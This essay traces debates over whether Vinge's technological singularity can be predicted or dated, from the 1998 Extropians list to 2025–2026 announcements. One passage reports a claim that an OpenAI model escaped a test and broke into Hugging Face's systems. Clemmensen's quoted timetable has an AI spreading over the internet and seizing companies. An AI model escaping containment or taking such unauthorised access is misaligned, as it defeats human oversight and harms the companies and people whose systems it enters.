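Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them afterward. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Vinge thought, he would catch up in a day or two and probably enjoy himself. Nobody could bring a goldfish up to date in the same way. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge pointed out that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he and his interviewer were having.

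Vinge assumed that superhuman minds would be as far above people as people are above goldfish, and that those minds would decide what happens next. If so, people wouldn't understand the resulting world, and he inferred from this that they can't predict it either.

Another, more specific reason was that ideas such as good and evil might stop making sense if superhuman minds could copy themselves and merge, as he expected. Those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

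Others have argued that nobody can predict an agent more intelligent than themselves, which is true of the details of what the agent does but not always of the outcome. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will win, but not every move the champion will make, because anyone who could do that could play just as well.

### The objections of 1998

In most of Vinge's earlier conversations, people had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. Vinge noted in his replies that the 1998 commenters more often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

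Hanson denied that a mind can never understand a much more intelligent one. He thought understanding depended mainly on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas at all. Goldfish apparently can't, while people have general language and can reason about things they have never encountered. He wrote that even a very stupid computer program can take in almost anything explained in enough detail. He saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn any new concepts they needed to understand a stronger mind. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does.

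Damien Sullivan made a similar argument about computers. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can. The gap between a person and a superhuman mind would then resemble the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, rather than the gap between a wristwatch and a computer.

This is a good objection to the goldfish comparison, because no amount of time would help the goldfish. But it doesn't show that people could understand a superhuman mind well enough for practical purposes. Sullivan acknowledged that some ideas may have too many parts for a person to remember. If an explanation takes ten thousand years to read, a person may be able to follow any step without ever grasping the whole.

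Michael Nielsen criticised the use of unpredictability to define the singularity. He considered an event predictable to some degree if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but the available evidence strongly favoured Clinton. A future would be completely unpredictable only if people had no reason to favour any outcome.

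Physics already rules out some outcomes. If nothing can signal faster than light, no superhuman machine will send a question to the Andromeda galaxy and get an answer within five million years. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so people may find further limits without waiting for new physics.

Nielsen found another limit in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a computer receives a short description of an enormous circuit and must work out the circuit's output. Mathematicians have proved that, in the hardest cases, the time an ordinary computer needs grows roughly exponentially with the length of the description. Nielsen overstated this result when he wrote that the proof also covered quantum computers.

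He admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about future politics or economics. That is a large gap, since the singularity is supposed to change human affairs.

In the posts by him and his colleagues, Hal Finney considered the analogy from the animal's side, using insects instead of goldfish. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything but have a built-in model of the world, which helps them find food and avoid danger. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived among people while knowing nothing about human thought. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds.

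The butterfly's rule is enough to refute total unpredictability, but it gives people little reassurance about superhuman minds. Natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over many generations as the badly fitted ones died, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time. The rule also fails when people do something that no other large animal does, such as spraying a field with insecticide.

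Bostrom thought people could predict much more, because they will either build the superhuman minds or become them. If the builders give a superintelligence the values they intend, it will use its power to make the world fit them, so a forecaster would need to work out which values the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that there may be only a few plausible sets of values, each leading to its own final state. He also expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

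Such forecasts would be abstract. Someone might know that a superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, but not how it would arrange matter to do so or what living there would feel like. Bostrom also assumed that nobody would make a serious mistake in setting a superintelligence's values. By the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought such mistakes were much harder to avoid.

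Dan Clemmensen, another list member, had raised a more general difficulty in July 1998, after Hanson offered one of his own papers as a mathematical prediction about life after the singularity. Clemmensen praised the reasoning but objected that it started from reasonable but unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be structured and what it would want. Bostrom's forecasts also start from such assumptions. They are still useful if the assumptions are more likely than the alternatives, and a forecast only has to be better than a guess to count against the claim that life after the singularity is unpredictable.

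### What Vinge conceded

Bostrom and Hanson had a practical reason to care whether people could predict anything about the world after the singularity. If they couldn't, Bostrom wrote, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the many fans of his who rebuked people for even attempting an analysis.

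Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He relied instead on the second of his two points, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". His statement of the singularity needed only this milder claim. He had also come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while a vast unconscious organisation supplied it with extraordinarily good intuitions. People can imagine such a being because most of what goes on in their own minds is also unconscious.

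He continued to support the strong claim as an intuition. In the interview with Orban ten years later, he still placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. But he enjoyed speculating about what lay beyond it, and thought such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to and argued about timing instead. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of progress. But Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

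The milder claim is easier to defend but harder to date, because being less understandable is a matter of degree. Vinge's story about Mark Twain suggests a better test: whether anyone could explain the present to an intelligent person from a few decades ago. By that test, people had not reached the limit by December 2026. An engineer from 1998 would be astonished to hear that people chat with computer programs and sometimes mistake them for humans, but would understand what that meant. Nobody can explain in detail how such a program chooses its words, but that was already true of human speakers in 1998.

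### Whose horizon it is

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that nobody can determine exactly. He wrote that every prediction has an observer who estimates chosen quantities a certain time ahead. A horizon therefore has no date until somebody specifies the forecaster, the quantities and the required accuracy. Technology executives who announce that humanity has passed the event horizon don't specify these.

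Chislenko thought most people had no useful model of how technology and society were changing together, so for them the singularity had already arrived. He also thought large research organisations might one day predict the whole system better than anyone had before.

Suppose that in 2026 a shopkeeper and a team of economists both forecast which jobs people will do in their city. A forecast is useful if it is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. The shopkeeper can make useful forecasts up to five years ahead and the economists up to 15, so their horizons are 2031 and 2041. The year 2036 is beyond the shopkeeper's horizon but within the economists'. The shopkeeper's horizon will reach 2036 in 2031 if they can still forecast five years ahead, even if nothing special happens in the city.

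Krieger and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Vinge's singularity. They wrote that if it is the time beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future, one would expect it to recede, because "the horizon moves with us". Mike Lorrey, a list member, went further in September 1998. He expected people to become more intelligent as they approached the singularity, so they would see further ahead just as change was speeding up. He concluded that the singularity will always be in the future.

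Lorrey thought that the internet culture of 1998 was already beyond what some people in less technological societies could have predicted. On his view, people who keep up with technology never reach the singularity, but it may have happened long ago for people who don't.

However, people can catch up with a horizon that recedes slowly enough. In a passage from the 1993 essay that Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge* (2002) quotes, Vinge compared the singularity to a shock wave in a flowing gas, which "moves closer as we accelerate". Suppose that faster change takes six months off the economists' foresight every year:

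| Date of forecast | Horizon if foresight stays at 15 years | Horizon if foresight shrinks by six months a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2041 | 2041 |
| 2036 | 2051 | 2046 |
| 2046 | 2061 | 2051 |
| 2056 | 2071 | 2056 |

If foresight shrinks, the horizon recedes by only six months a year, and the economists reach it in 2056, when they can no longer forecast jobs at all. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* similarly describes the singularity as a horizon "that can be approached" and then crossed. Lorrey's conclusion holds only if people's foresight improves enough to make up for the acceleration. Foresight might improve that much in people who enhance their own intelligence, but this is much less likely in people who don't.

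Sullivan wrote that progress will bewilder anyone who stands still, as the first modern humans would have bewildered a chimpanzee. Vinge's idea seemed to require that even the people causing the change and following it closely would lose track of it. Sullivan found this implausible, but it suggests a definite threshold. The singularity could be the date when the best-informed unenhanced people can no longer forecast some stated quantity better than a simple rule can.

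Researchers could test this by scoring published forecasts, but nobody will know until 2041 whether people in 2026 could forecast 15 years ahead. The date would also depend on which quantity they forecast, since people might lose the ability to forecast jobs decades before they lost the ability to forecast births.

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the singularity could be dated by a disappearance rather than by anyone's failure to predict it. Some characters miss the event because they are in suspended animation, and wake to find the rest of humanity gone. They can't tell what happened, but they could in principle work out when humanity disappeared.

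### Why Vinge kept the word "singularity"

Vinge answered supporters of the term "horizon" on 19 September 1998. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would be right to call the change a horizon, and he liked the word's suggestion that change would continue. But he thought it made the transition sound too much like earlier ones. People had adapted to past technology because the human mind is flexible, but this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or a goldfish and a human.

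He also thought the image of a horizon implies that the traveller remains the same person. He compared enhancement to an embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it seems odd to describe it as the embryo moving towards its horizon.

*Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) reproduces the *Wired* interview in which Vinge had already used this comparison. He also compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. In a bathtub of water the dye is still pretty blue, and in a swimming pool some of the colour is visible, but in the Atlantic it is lost. When Kelly objected that such growth sounded like birth rather than death, Vinge replied that it was still "the end of Kevin Kelly".

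If Vinge was right, the person who set out towards the horizon would eventually cease to exist. Chislenko had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He advised people to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. A process can survive any amount of change, so the horizon could keep receding from it for ever.

Vinge's reply to Lorrey is a good one, because a limit on prediction that moves further away for enhanced minds may still hold for everyone else. But it does not supply a date. In Vinge's comparison, the original person is like dye that gets paler each time it is poured into something larger, and nobody can say exactly when that person has gone. To date the event, he has to return to his original criterion, the first intelligence greater than human, which does not depend on what any particular observer can foresee.

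## Whether one datable event is the right thing to look for

Vinge dated the singularity by the first intelligence greater than human, but other people used the word for other events. Two forecasts of "the singularity" for 2040 may therefore be predictions of different things. Critics have concluded that looking for one event is a mistake. Put together, their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

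1. The word "singularity" covers several thresholds.
2. Each threshold could come without the others.
3. Some of them are gradual or have no date.
4. A forecast of "the singularity" therefore has no fixed content.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five thresholds, each with an independent 30% chance of being crossed by 2040. The chance that at least one is crossed by then is 83%, and the chance that all five are is 0.2%. A forecaster could honestly give either figure as the chance of a singularity by 2040. But if the thresholds can only be crossed together, the chance is 30% whichever one people mean, and the ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast. The number of meanings therefore matters less than how closely the events depend on one another.

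### A singularity for every profession

On 11 September 1998, during the open debate on the Extropians list, Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that discussion soon broke up into a list of possibilities, and that nobody examined any one view closely enough to make progress. He had focused the discussion on Vinge's version to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

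The attempt failed within a week. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") when he saw how little Vinge's version contained. By then Sullivan had written that the singularity had already happened, and on the day Hanson gave up, Lorrey wrote that it never would happen.

Two days later Yudkowsky parodied the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In his verses, every man sees the singularity "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge the mathematician sees old theories breaking down, Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable change like earlier revolutions. The science-fiction writers, who have watched the government mismanage the space programme, expect only a few people to enter and others to hold them back. Yudkowsky includes himself as a man who loves intelligence and therefore ranks the singularity above everything else, and the parody ends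 with all of them still debating.

This explanation of why the definitions multiplied is convincing, but it is also a reason to distrust them. Someone who picks an event from his own field has not shown that it matters more than the other proposed events.

Several people tried instead to sort out the different meanings of "singularity". In 1998 Sandberg distinguished the "Transcension", in which people become more than human and unknowable, from the inflexion point and the prediction horizon. He thought the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it encouraged people to stop asking questions and treat the future as destiny. By 2010 his list had grown to nine meanings, and he warned that writers often conflated things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen in parallel.

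Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* divided the field into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He thought the modest versions of these ideas supported one another but the bold versions conflicted, so a person couldn't consistently believe all three in full. For example, if technology follows a curve so regular that forecasters can date future inventions, it is hard to argue that nobody can see past the first superhuman mind.

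Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, defended the word "singularity" by arguing that all careful accounts of one expected by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Limiting the claim to careful accounts excludes a good deal, including the Extropian FAQ's inflexion point, which is the moment when acceleration stops and does not require superintelligence. Eden also allowed the discontinuity to last anything from a few hours to several decades, so his definition gives some description of what is being forecast without giving it a date.

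The disagreement persisted 27 years after Hanson's complaint. In November 2025 the list member John Clark (2025), in *When will the singularity happen?*, answered with AI company heads' predictions of when machines would surpass people. Russell Standish, an Australian programmer, replied that a singularity also required superhuman AI to improve itself and its hardware, so that growth became hyperbolic, and to control the means of production. Clark thought the usual forecasts far too conservative, while Standish thought 15 to 20 years was about right. They also disagreed about the speed of progress, but evidence on speed could not have reconciled their dates because they were dating different events.

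### Change without a date

Max More ended his comment for the 1998 discussion by predicting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He expected superintelligences to join the existing economy and to work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around them. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought the idea of a world transformed overnight came more easily to computer scientists than to economists.

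He accepted that the first superintelligence might appear suddenly and denied only that its effects would be sudden. On his argument, the event can still be dated but is less closely tied to the upheaval. Chislenko went further and no longer believed in any single point after which development would speed up infinitely or break off unpredictably. He expected periods of accelerating growth in many separate areas.

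Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, observed that adding a simple term for resistance to an equation removes its singularity, and that the real world always has some resistance. He thought that a small group might advance out of sight while most of humanity barely noticed. If so, there would be no event that most people could date.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks later called the singularity "a period" rather than a point in time. That is a sensible forecast, but "singularity" is an odd word for a period. Although a period can have a first day, as a war does, Brooks expected engineers to build more and more capable machines at an uneven pace, with nothing to mark the beginning.

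Tim Tyler made the most complete case against dating the singularity in *The Singularity is Nonsense*. He argued that machines will overtake people gradually, because people differ widely in intelligence. Machines are also already far ahead at some tasks and far behind at others, which makes the point of overtaking even harder to identify, and they already help to design other machines. Tyler concluded that nobody would ever look back and say that the singularity happened on a particular date. He thought dating it by some unique technological event was about as silly as saying that a "sociological singularity" occurred in the 1960s, and he preferred Good's term "intelligence explosion".

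Sandberg noticed that writers also disagreed about whether the important thing was an event, a process or a long trend. His nine meanings differ greatly in this respect:

| Meaning on Sandberg's list | Could it have a date? |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No, it is a trend |
| Self-improving technology | No, people have used tools to make better tools for centuries |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, if it is fast |
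| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes, if people agree on a test |
| Prediction horizon | A different one for each forecaster |
| Phase transition to new forms of organisation | Probably only a rough period |
| Complexity disaster, in which growth makes society unstable until a crisis comes | Yes, if the crisis is sudden |
| Inflexion point | Yes, though perhaps only in hindsight |
| Infinite progress | An exact one, but hardly anyone thinks it can happen |

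None of the nine kinds of singularity is a particular invention. An assembler or an uploaded mind might set off several of them, so there are more than nine possible forecasts. Sandberg added that each kind might be local or global, and fast or slow.

Some thresholds are gradual or have no date, but this proves less than Tyler thought. Recessions are gradual too, and a committee of American economists still names the month in which each one starts. In December 2008 it announced that the US economy had begun to shrink after December 2007. It can do this because its members use an agreed set of figures, such as employment and income. People who want to date a gradual singularity lack an agreed measure, which is a different problem from the lack of a sudden jump.

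Steady progress can also produce a fairly sudden event. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate and human intelligence falls within a narrow band. Suppose a machine's score rises 10 points a year from zero, and all people score between 490 and 510. The machine trails everyone for 49 years and then passes them all in the next two. Vinge made the same point when he said that computers would probably be as smart as humans "but only briefly". However, the model depends on a single scale of intelligence, and machines have passed people on separate abilities decades apart.

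### When one threshold brings the others

The objection is much weaker if crossing one threshold soon leads to crossing the rest. Dan Clemmensen argued this in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), two years before Hanson's discussion. He wrote that nanotechnology, genetic engineering, neural implants or AI could each bring about the singularity. The result would be an entity far more intelligent than people, which could then develop whichever of the other technologies it wanted. To observers, they might all seem to arrive at the same time.

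Clemmensen gave a timetable for the path he thought most likely:

- A computer system and one or more people, working together, become modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He defined intelligence as "technical creativity".
- The system rewrites its own software and spreads to all the computers on the internet. This takes a few hours at most.
- It gains control of suitable companies and has them make automated machine tools. Even an organiser of human intelligence would need only between a few days and three weeks.
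- It uses the tools to build assemblers, and from then on people can't follow what it does.

If this is roughly right, asking which threshold is the singularity is like asking which day the First World War began. A gunman shot the Austrian archduke on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Britain entered on 4 August. Historians can argue for any of these dates, but someone who predicted in 1900 that a great European war would begin in 1914 would have been right whichever they chose. Similarly, a forecaster who can't tell whether superhuman AI will come in 2035 or 2045 has little reason to worry about a gap of three weeks between thresholds. Bostrom thought a few years might separate superintelligence and nanotechnology, but even that would be short compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

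This is the strongest answer to the critics, because it accepts that the word has many meanings and denies that this matters. But it works only if the first threshold supplies the ability to invent the rest, and if inventing is the slow part of the work. Clemmensen assumed that factories would respond quickly enough for his system to order machine tools and have them within weeks. Other steps are harder to speed up, since chip factories take years to build and doctors need years to learn whether a treatment makes people live longer. If three such steps follow one another and each takes a decade, the "single event" lasts 30 years.

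How close together the thresholds must be depends on what counts as one historical event, and Hanson's work on long-term growth suggests a standard. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that three modes of exponential growth fitted two million years of world output well. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the old mode. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was one event even though it lasted for generations, and the next transition would have to take less than about six years to count as one.

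Some of the thresholds are already separated by much more time than that. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a supercomputer reached Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005. As of December 2026, nobody has a general-purpose assembler, an uploaded human mind or medicine at escape velocity. Clemmensen could answer that chess programs and fast computers were never supposed to start the process. He thought the hardware of 1996 was probably already good enough and only the software was missing. This is a fair answer, but it removes brain-equivalent hardware from the events expected to happen together and leaves superhuman technical creativity as the likely trigger.

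AI has arguably now reached this in one field. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October OpenAI put online 722 mathematical papers on more than 370 outstanding problems, generated by a model it had not yet released. Clemmensen's timetable would have put assemblers within reach in about three weeks, but two months later there were none. Either creativity in mathematics is not enough, or the timetable was much too short. Kahn also reports that mathematicians expect to spend months and perhaps years working out what the proofs mean, the kind of delay More predicted.

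If superhuman intelligence in the full sense has not arrived, Clemmensen's main claim is still untested. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, the six-year standard would require assemblers, uploads and the rest by about 2033. Until then, only people who expect a fast takeoff can reasonably treat the thresholds as one event. Anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to say which threshold they are forecasting.

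### A vague word and a real event

The vagueness of Vinge's idea did not worry Yudkowsky. In another reply to Hanson on 11 September 1998, he described the idea as a paradigm, correct but too abstract to test as it stood. People could test it by building a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. He listed six subjects the argument would depend on, including the growth of computing power, the behaviour of an AI that rewrites itself, and the reaction of human society. Researchers can collect evidence on each without first agreeing on what the singularity is.

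Scientists have often worked successfully with a word before they could say what it referred to. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 without a theory of what genes were made of, and Alfred Sturtevant drew the first map of genes on a chromosome in 1913, four decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Breeders could count how many offspring inherited a trait, so they could agree about results while disagreeing about causes. Futurists had nothing comparable to count, so the example supports using "singularity" as a label for a group of research questions, but not as the name of a datable event.

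In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter suggested organising such research by collecting all the scenarios, including those without a singularity, and listing the questions on which they differed. Each question would become one axis of a matrix, and each cell would hold one combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 cells, many of which nobody had thought about. This turns the list of possibilities that Hanson complained about into something useful, but it means giving up a single event. Porter did not take the exercise too seriously, and at the end of the debate he announced that he had discovered what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

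Yudkowsky also gave Hanson a bolder answer, that for Hanson the singularity was a concept in Vinge's mind, while for him it was "a real event that happens to a civilization". On this view, Vinge had noticed the event rather than invented it, so what he had meant by the word didn't matter. If the event came about through surgery on human brains, Yudkowsky's detailed account of self-improving AI would be irrelevant, but the singularity would still have happened.

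People can disagree about what something is and still talk about the same thing when they can point to it. Astronomers who disagreed about what comets were made of could still look at the same comet. Nobody can point to a future event, so a forecaster has to describe it well enough for others to recognise it. Edmond Halley did this when he predicted that a comet would return in 1758. He had worked out its orbit, so astronomers knew which comet he meant.

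Yudkowsky's description combined unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, changes in the basic rules, and positive feedback. If all four occur within a short time, he will have been right that the event was real and that the argument over definitions was unimportant. But if superhuman machines appear and people understand them reasonably well, no observation will settle whether Earth has had its singularity. His answer therefore also depends on the thresholds being crossed at about the same time.

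### Announcements that it has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several well-known people announced that the singularity had started. Their statements are a good test of the objection, because if the word has a fixed meaning, they should all have been describing the same thing.

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He also wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", on a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. A curve that looks the same from every point can't show where the event horizon is, so he must have had another criterion. One candidate in the essay is that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, since hundreds of millions of people relied on it. The other is that researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called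 a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help.

On a podcast in July 2026 Altman dropped the qualifications and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam quotes several researchers' reactions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed this, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman but used a different criterion. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Barrat took this as evidence that AI was no longer under human control.

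Elon Musk's statements are harder to tie to one event. LaPresse (2026) reported in January that Musk said humanity had entered the singularity, which he described as a point of no return. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February he called a website where AI agents posted messages to one another the beginning of the singularity. In July he said again that "we are in the Singularity" and added that AI was already superhuman at many things, according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026). These statements could all be true if the beginning lasts for months, but a point of no return, AI agents posting to one another and superhuman ability at many tasks are three different criteria. Electrek (2026) also notes that Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

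In an August letter to investors, the payments company Stripe (2026) said it had decided that the singularity began on 1 January 2026. It explained that long-run trends had turned sharply upwards, including the rate at which people were starting new firms. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, had already told an audience in the spring that the company was counting the days and had reached day 119 (Stripe, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*).

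According to figures Kahn obtained, the number of companies incorporated through Stripe's own service had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, the largest jump the company had seen. The typical new business of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of official American data that found the number of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had hardly changed.

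Of all the announcements, this comes closest to naming an event that others could check. It also proves Tyler literally wrong, since somebody has now looked back and named a date. But the evidence is less exact than the date, because Stripe told Kahn only that unusual and lasting spikes had begun in January. Stripe's customers are also not typical of the economy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that 88% of the companies on a leading list of AI start-ups build on Stripe's platform. The criterion is unrelated to Vinge's, because new firms could multiply without any mind becoming superhuman. It is also nearly the opposite of the Extropian FAQ's inflexion point, since Stripe was describing growth that had sped up.

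Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. According to Kahn, he attributed to Vinge the definition that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. That is closer to how Vinge read von Neumann's remark, a view Vinge rejected as a description of his own event. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. *AI Radar #27* quotes him as saying in May that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase does not give a definite starting point, and Hassabis did not say what the singularity itself would be.

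The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that Altman's essay never defined the term. He was right, and the same complaint applies to most of the others. Two South African experts, the investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, did better in August. They agreed that the test was whether AI could improve itself, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). Sidley thought AI had passed, since Anthropic's model Claude would design and write its own successor with human oversight "only at the edges". Rosman thought it had not. Further evidence could settle their disagreement because it is about facts.

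People can hand over the work of improving AI to AI in stages, so Shivam's account of self-improvement is too simple. It treats self-improvement as a threshold that observers can in principle check, because a system is either doing it or not. If AI instantly does 80% of the work of building its successor, and people do the rest at their usual speed, each new model arrives five times as fast as before. At 90%, it arrives ten times as fast. Shivam reports that by July Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main systems, and Anthropic later gave a figure of over 90% for September. But writing code is only part of the research, and Axios noted in August that people still chose the goals, checked the results and ran the computers. AI had therefore not passed the strict test, which requires that people do nothing. Under a looser test, Sidley and Rosman would have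 to agree on a percentage before either could name a date.

Bostrom doubted that anyone would notice the moment of the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing it to crossing a black hole's event horizon, which a falling traveller would not notice. He saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI, which was highly capable but could not keep learning from its work. If the singularity is a point of no return, dating it requires showing when people lost the ability to turn back, as well as measuring what AI can do.

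Yudkowsky made an announcement of this kind long before Altman or Musk. On 18 September 1998 he wrote that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". He believed that, with the resources of a Manhattan Project and a large share of the computers then on the internet, he could build a superhuman AI in about ten years.

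## How the choice of threshold changes the forecast date

Ten years from September 1998 is 2008, a date Yudkowsky had already reached in October 1997 by what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". He observed that between 1980 and 1995 the projected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, and he extended the trend to find when the projected date would match the current year.

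In 1980 the event was forecast to be 55 years away, and in 1995 it was forecast to be 25 years away. The wait had shrunk by two years for every year that passed, one because time went by and one because the forecast date moved a year earlier. At that rate the remaining 25 years would run out in twelve and a half, so the singularity would come in mid-2007, which he rounded up to 2008.

In his reply to Yudkowsky the same day, Finney wrote that the singularity seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away, as AI had since the 1950s. He thought people could guess what technology would do in the next ten years but had no idea what would happen after 20, so they predicted wonders 20 to 30 years ahead, which left time for almost anything. If Finney was right, the forecast date moves a year later every year.

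The 1995 forecast fits both patterns, because 2020 was then 25 years away. Everything depends on the earlier one, and Finney asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky answered from memory that Moravec had calculated it for human-equivalent AI in about 1980, or perhaps 1984. Finney corrected Yudkowsky the next day with the two dates in Moravec's 1988 book. Drawing a line from each of these forecasts to the 1995 forecast of 2020 gives very different results:

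| Early forecast | Years away at the time | When the wait reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2035, if made in 1980 | 55 | 2007 |
| 2035, if made in 1984 | 51 | 2005 |
| 2030, made in 1988, for a $1,000 computer | 42 | 2005 |
| 2010, made in 1988, for a $10 million computer | 22 | Never, because the wait grew |

Moravec's two dates were for the same computing power at different prices, yet one supports Yudkowsky's pattern and the other supports Finney's.

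None of the early dates was for the singularity. Yudkowsky's trend began with a forecast of machines that equal people and ended with one of machines that surpass them. He didn't say who had forecast 2020, but AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives 2021 for a 1996 version of his own "Staring into the Singularity", which modelled computers that improve themselves. Finney also mixed the two events. He doubted that anyone had heard of the singularity in 1980, so his evidence from before then could only have been about AI.

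Yudkowsky dismissed the old AI forecasts as "wild optimism" rather than extrapolation from past progress. The distinction was fair, but his own extrapolation also failed, since 2008 passed without a singularity. Finney was also wrong in expecting chips to reach a limit before computing power per dollar had doubled five more times.

### Predictions and targets

Yudkowsky went on giving dates for years, and not all of them were predictions:

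| When he wrote | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2008 | The most probable date |
| September 1999 | 2020 | When AI researchers would succeed if he wasn't in charge |
| September 1999 | 2005 | When he would like to finish |
| 1999–2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | The target for a project |
| 2001 | 2008–2010 | The peak of his probability curve |
| January 2002 | 2008–2015 | The likelier part of a range from 2005 to 2020 |

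These dates vary by as much as 15 years, even within one message, because they mix predictions with targets and a conditional forecast. In September 1999, Yudkowsky gave both 2020, a forecast for a world without his project, and 2005, a date he wished for. Apart from the targets and that forecast, his predictions hardly moved in more than four years. Finney's rule would have pushed them back by about four years.

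In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave 2010 as his estimate of the deadline for building a superhuman AI before someone fought a war with nanotechnology. He wrote that it was "not the most likely date". He kept the old definition of the singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but his 2010 target was more demanding because it required a superhuman being with enough power to prevent catastrophe. A superhuman program that never left the laboratory would count as the singularity under his definition, even though it would not meet his goal.

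In January 2001 a reader, Jim Fehlinger, remarked that Yudkowsky's forecast had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky explained that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and that nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, that cut alone moves a hardware forecast from 2035 to between 2008 and 2015.

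His last reason was that he was asking a different question. He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension and started asking when he would have to act to be in time. A person can answer these questions with different dates without changing any opinion about the future. If the singularity might come anywhere from 2005 to 2020, a cautious person saving for old age plans for 2020 in case it comes late, while a cautious person who wants to influence it plans for 2005 in case it comes early.

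Yudkowsky's 2001 predictions also came with conditions. He put the chance below 5% at either end of the range, provided that the Singularity Institute existed and that no nuclear war or violent revolt against technology intervened. He extended the range to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for the singularity, and called a date of 2050 "absurd". He said he was exposing himself to a public test, which he failed, because nothing he would have counted had happened by the end of 2025. He has since asked readers to treat whatever he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person, but that does not cover his forecast of 2008 to 2015, which he gave in January 2002.

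### Just in time for the forecaster

Fehlinger noticed that he would be 83 in 2035 and called 2025 "a more comfortable target". Some observers suspected that such calculations influenced the forecasts.

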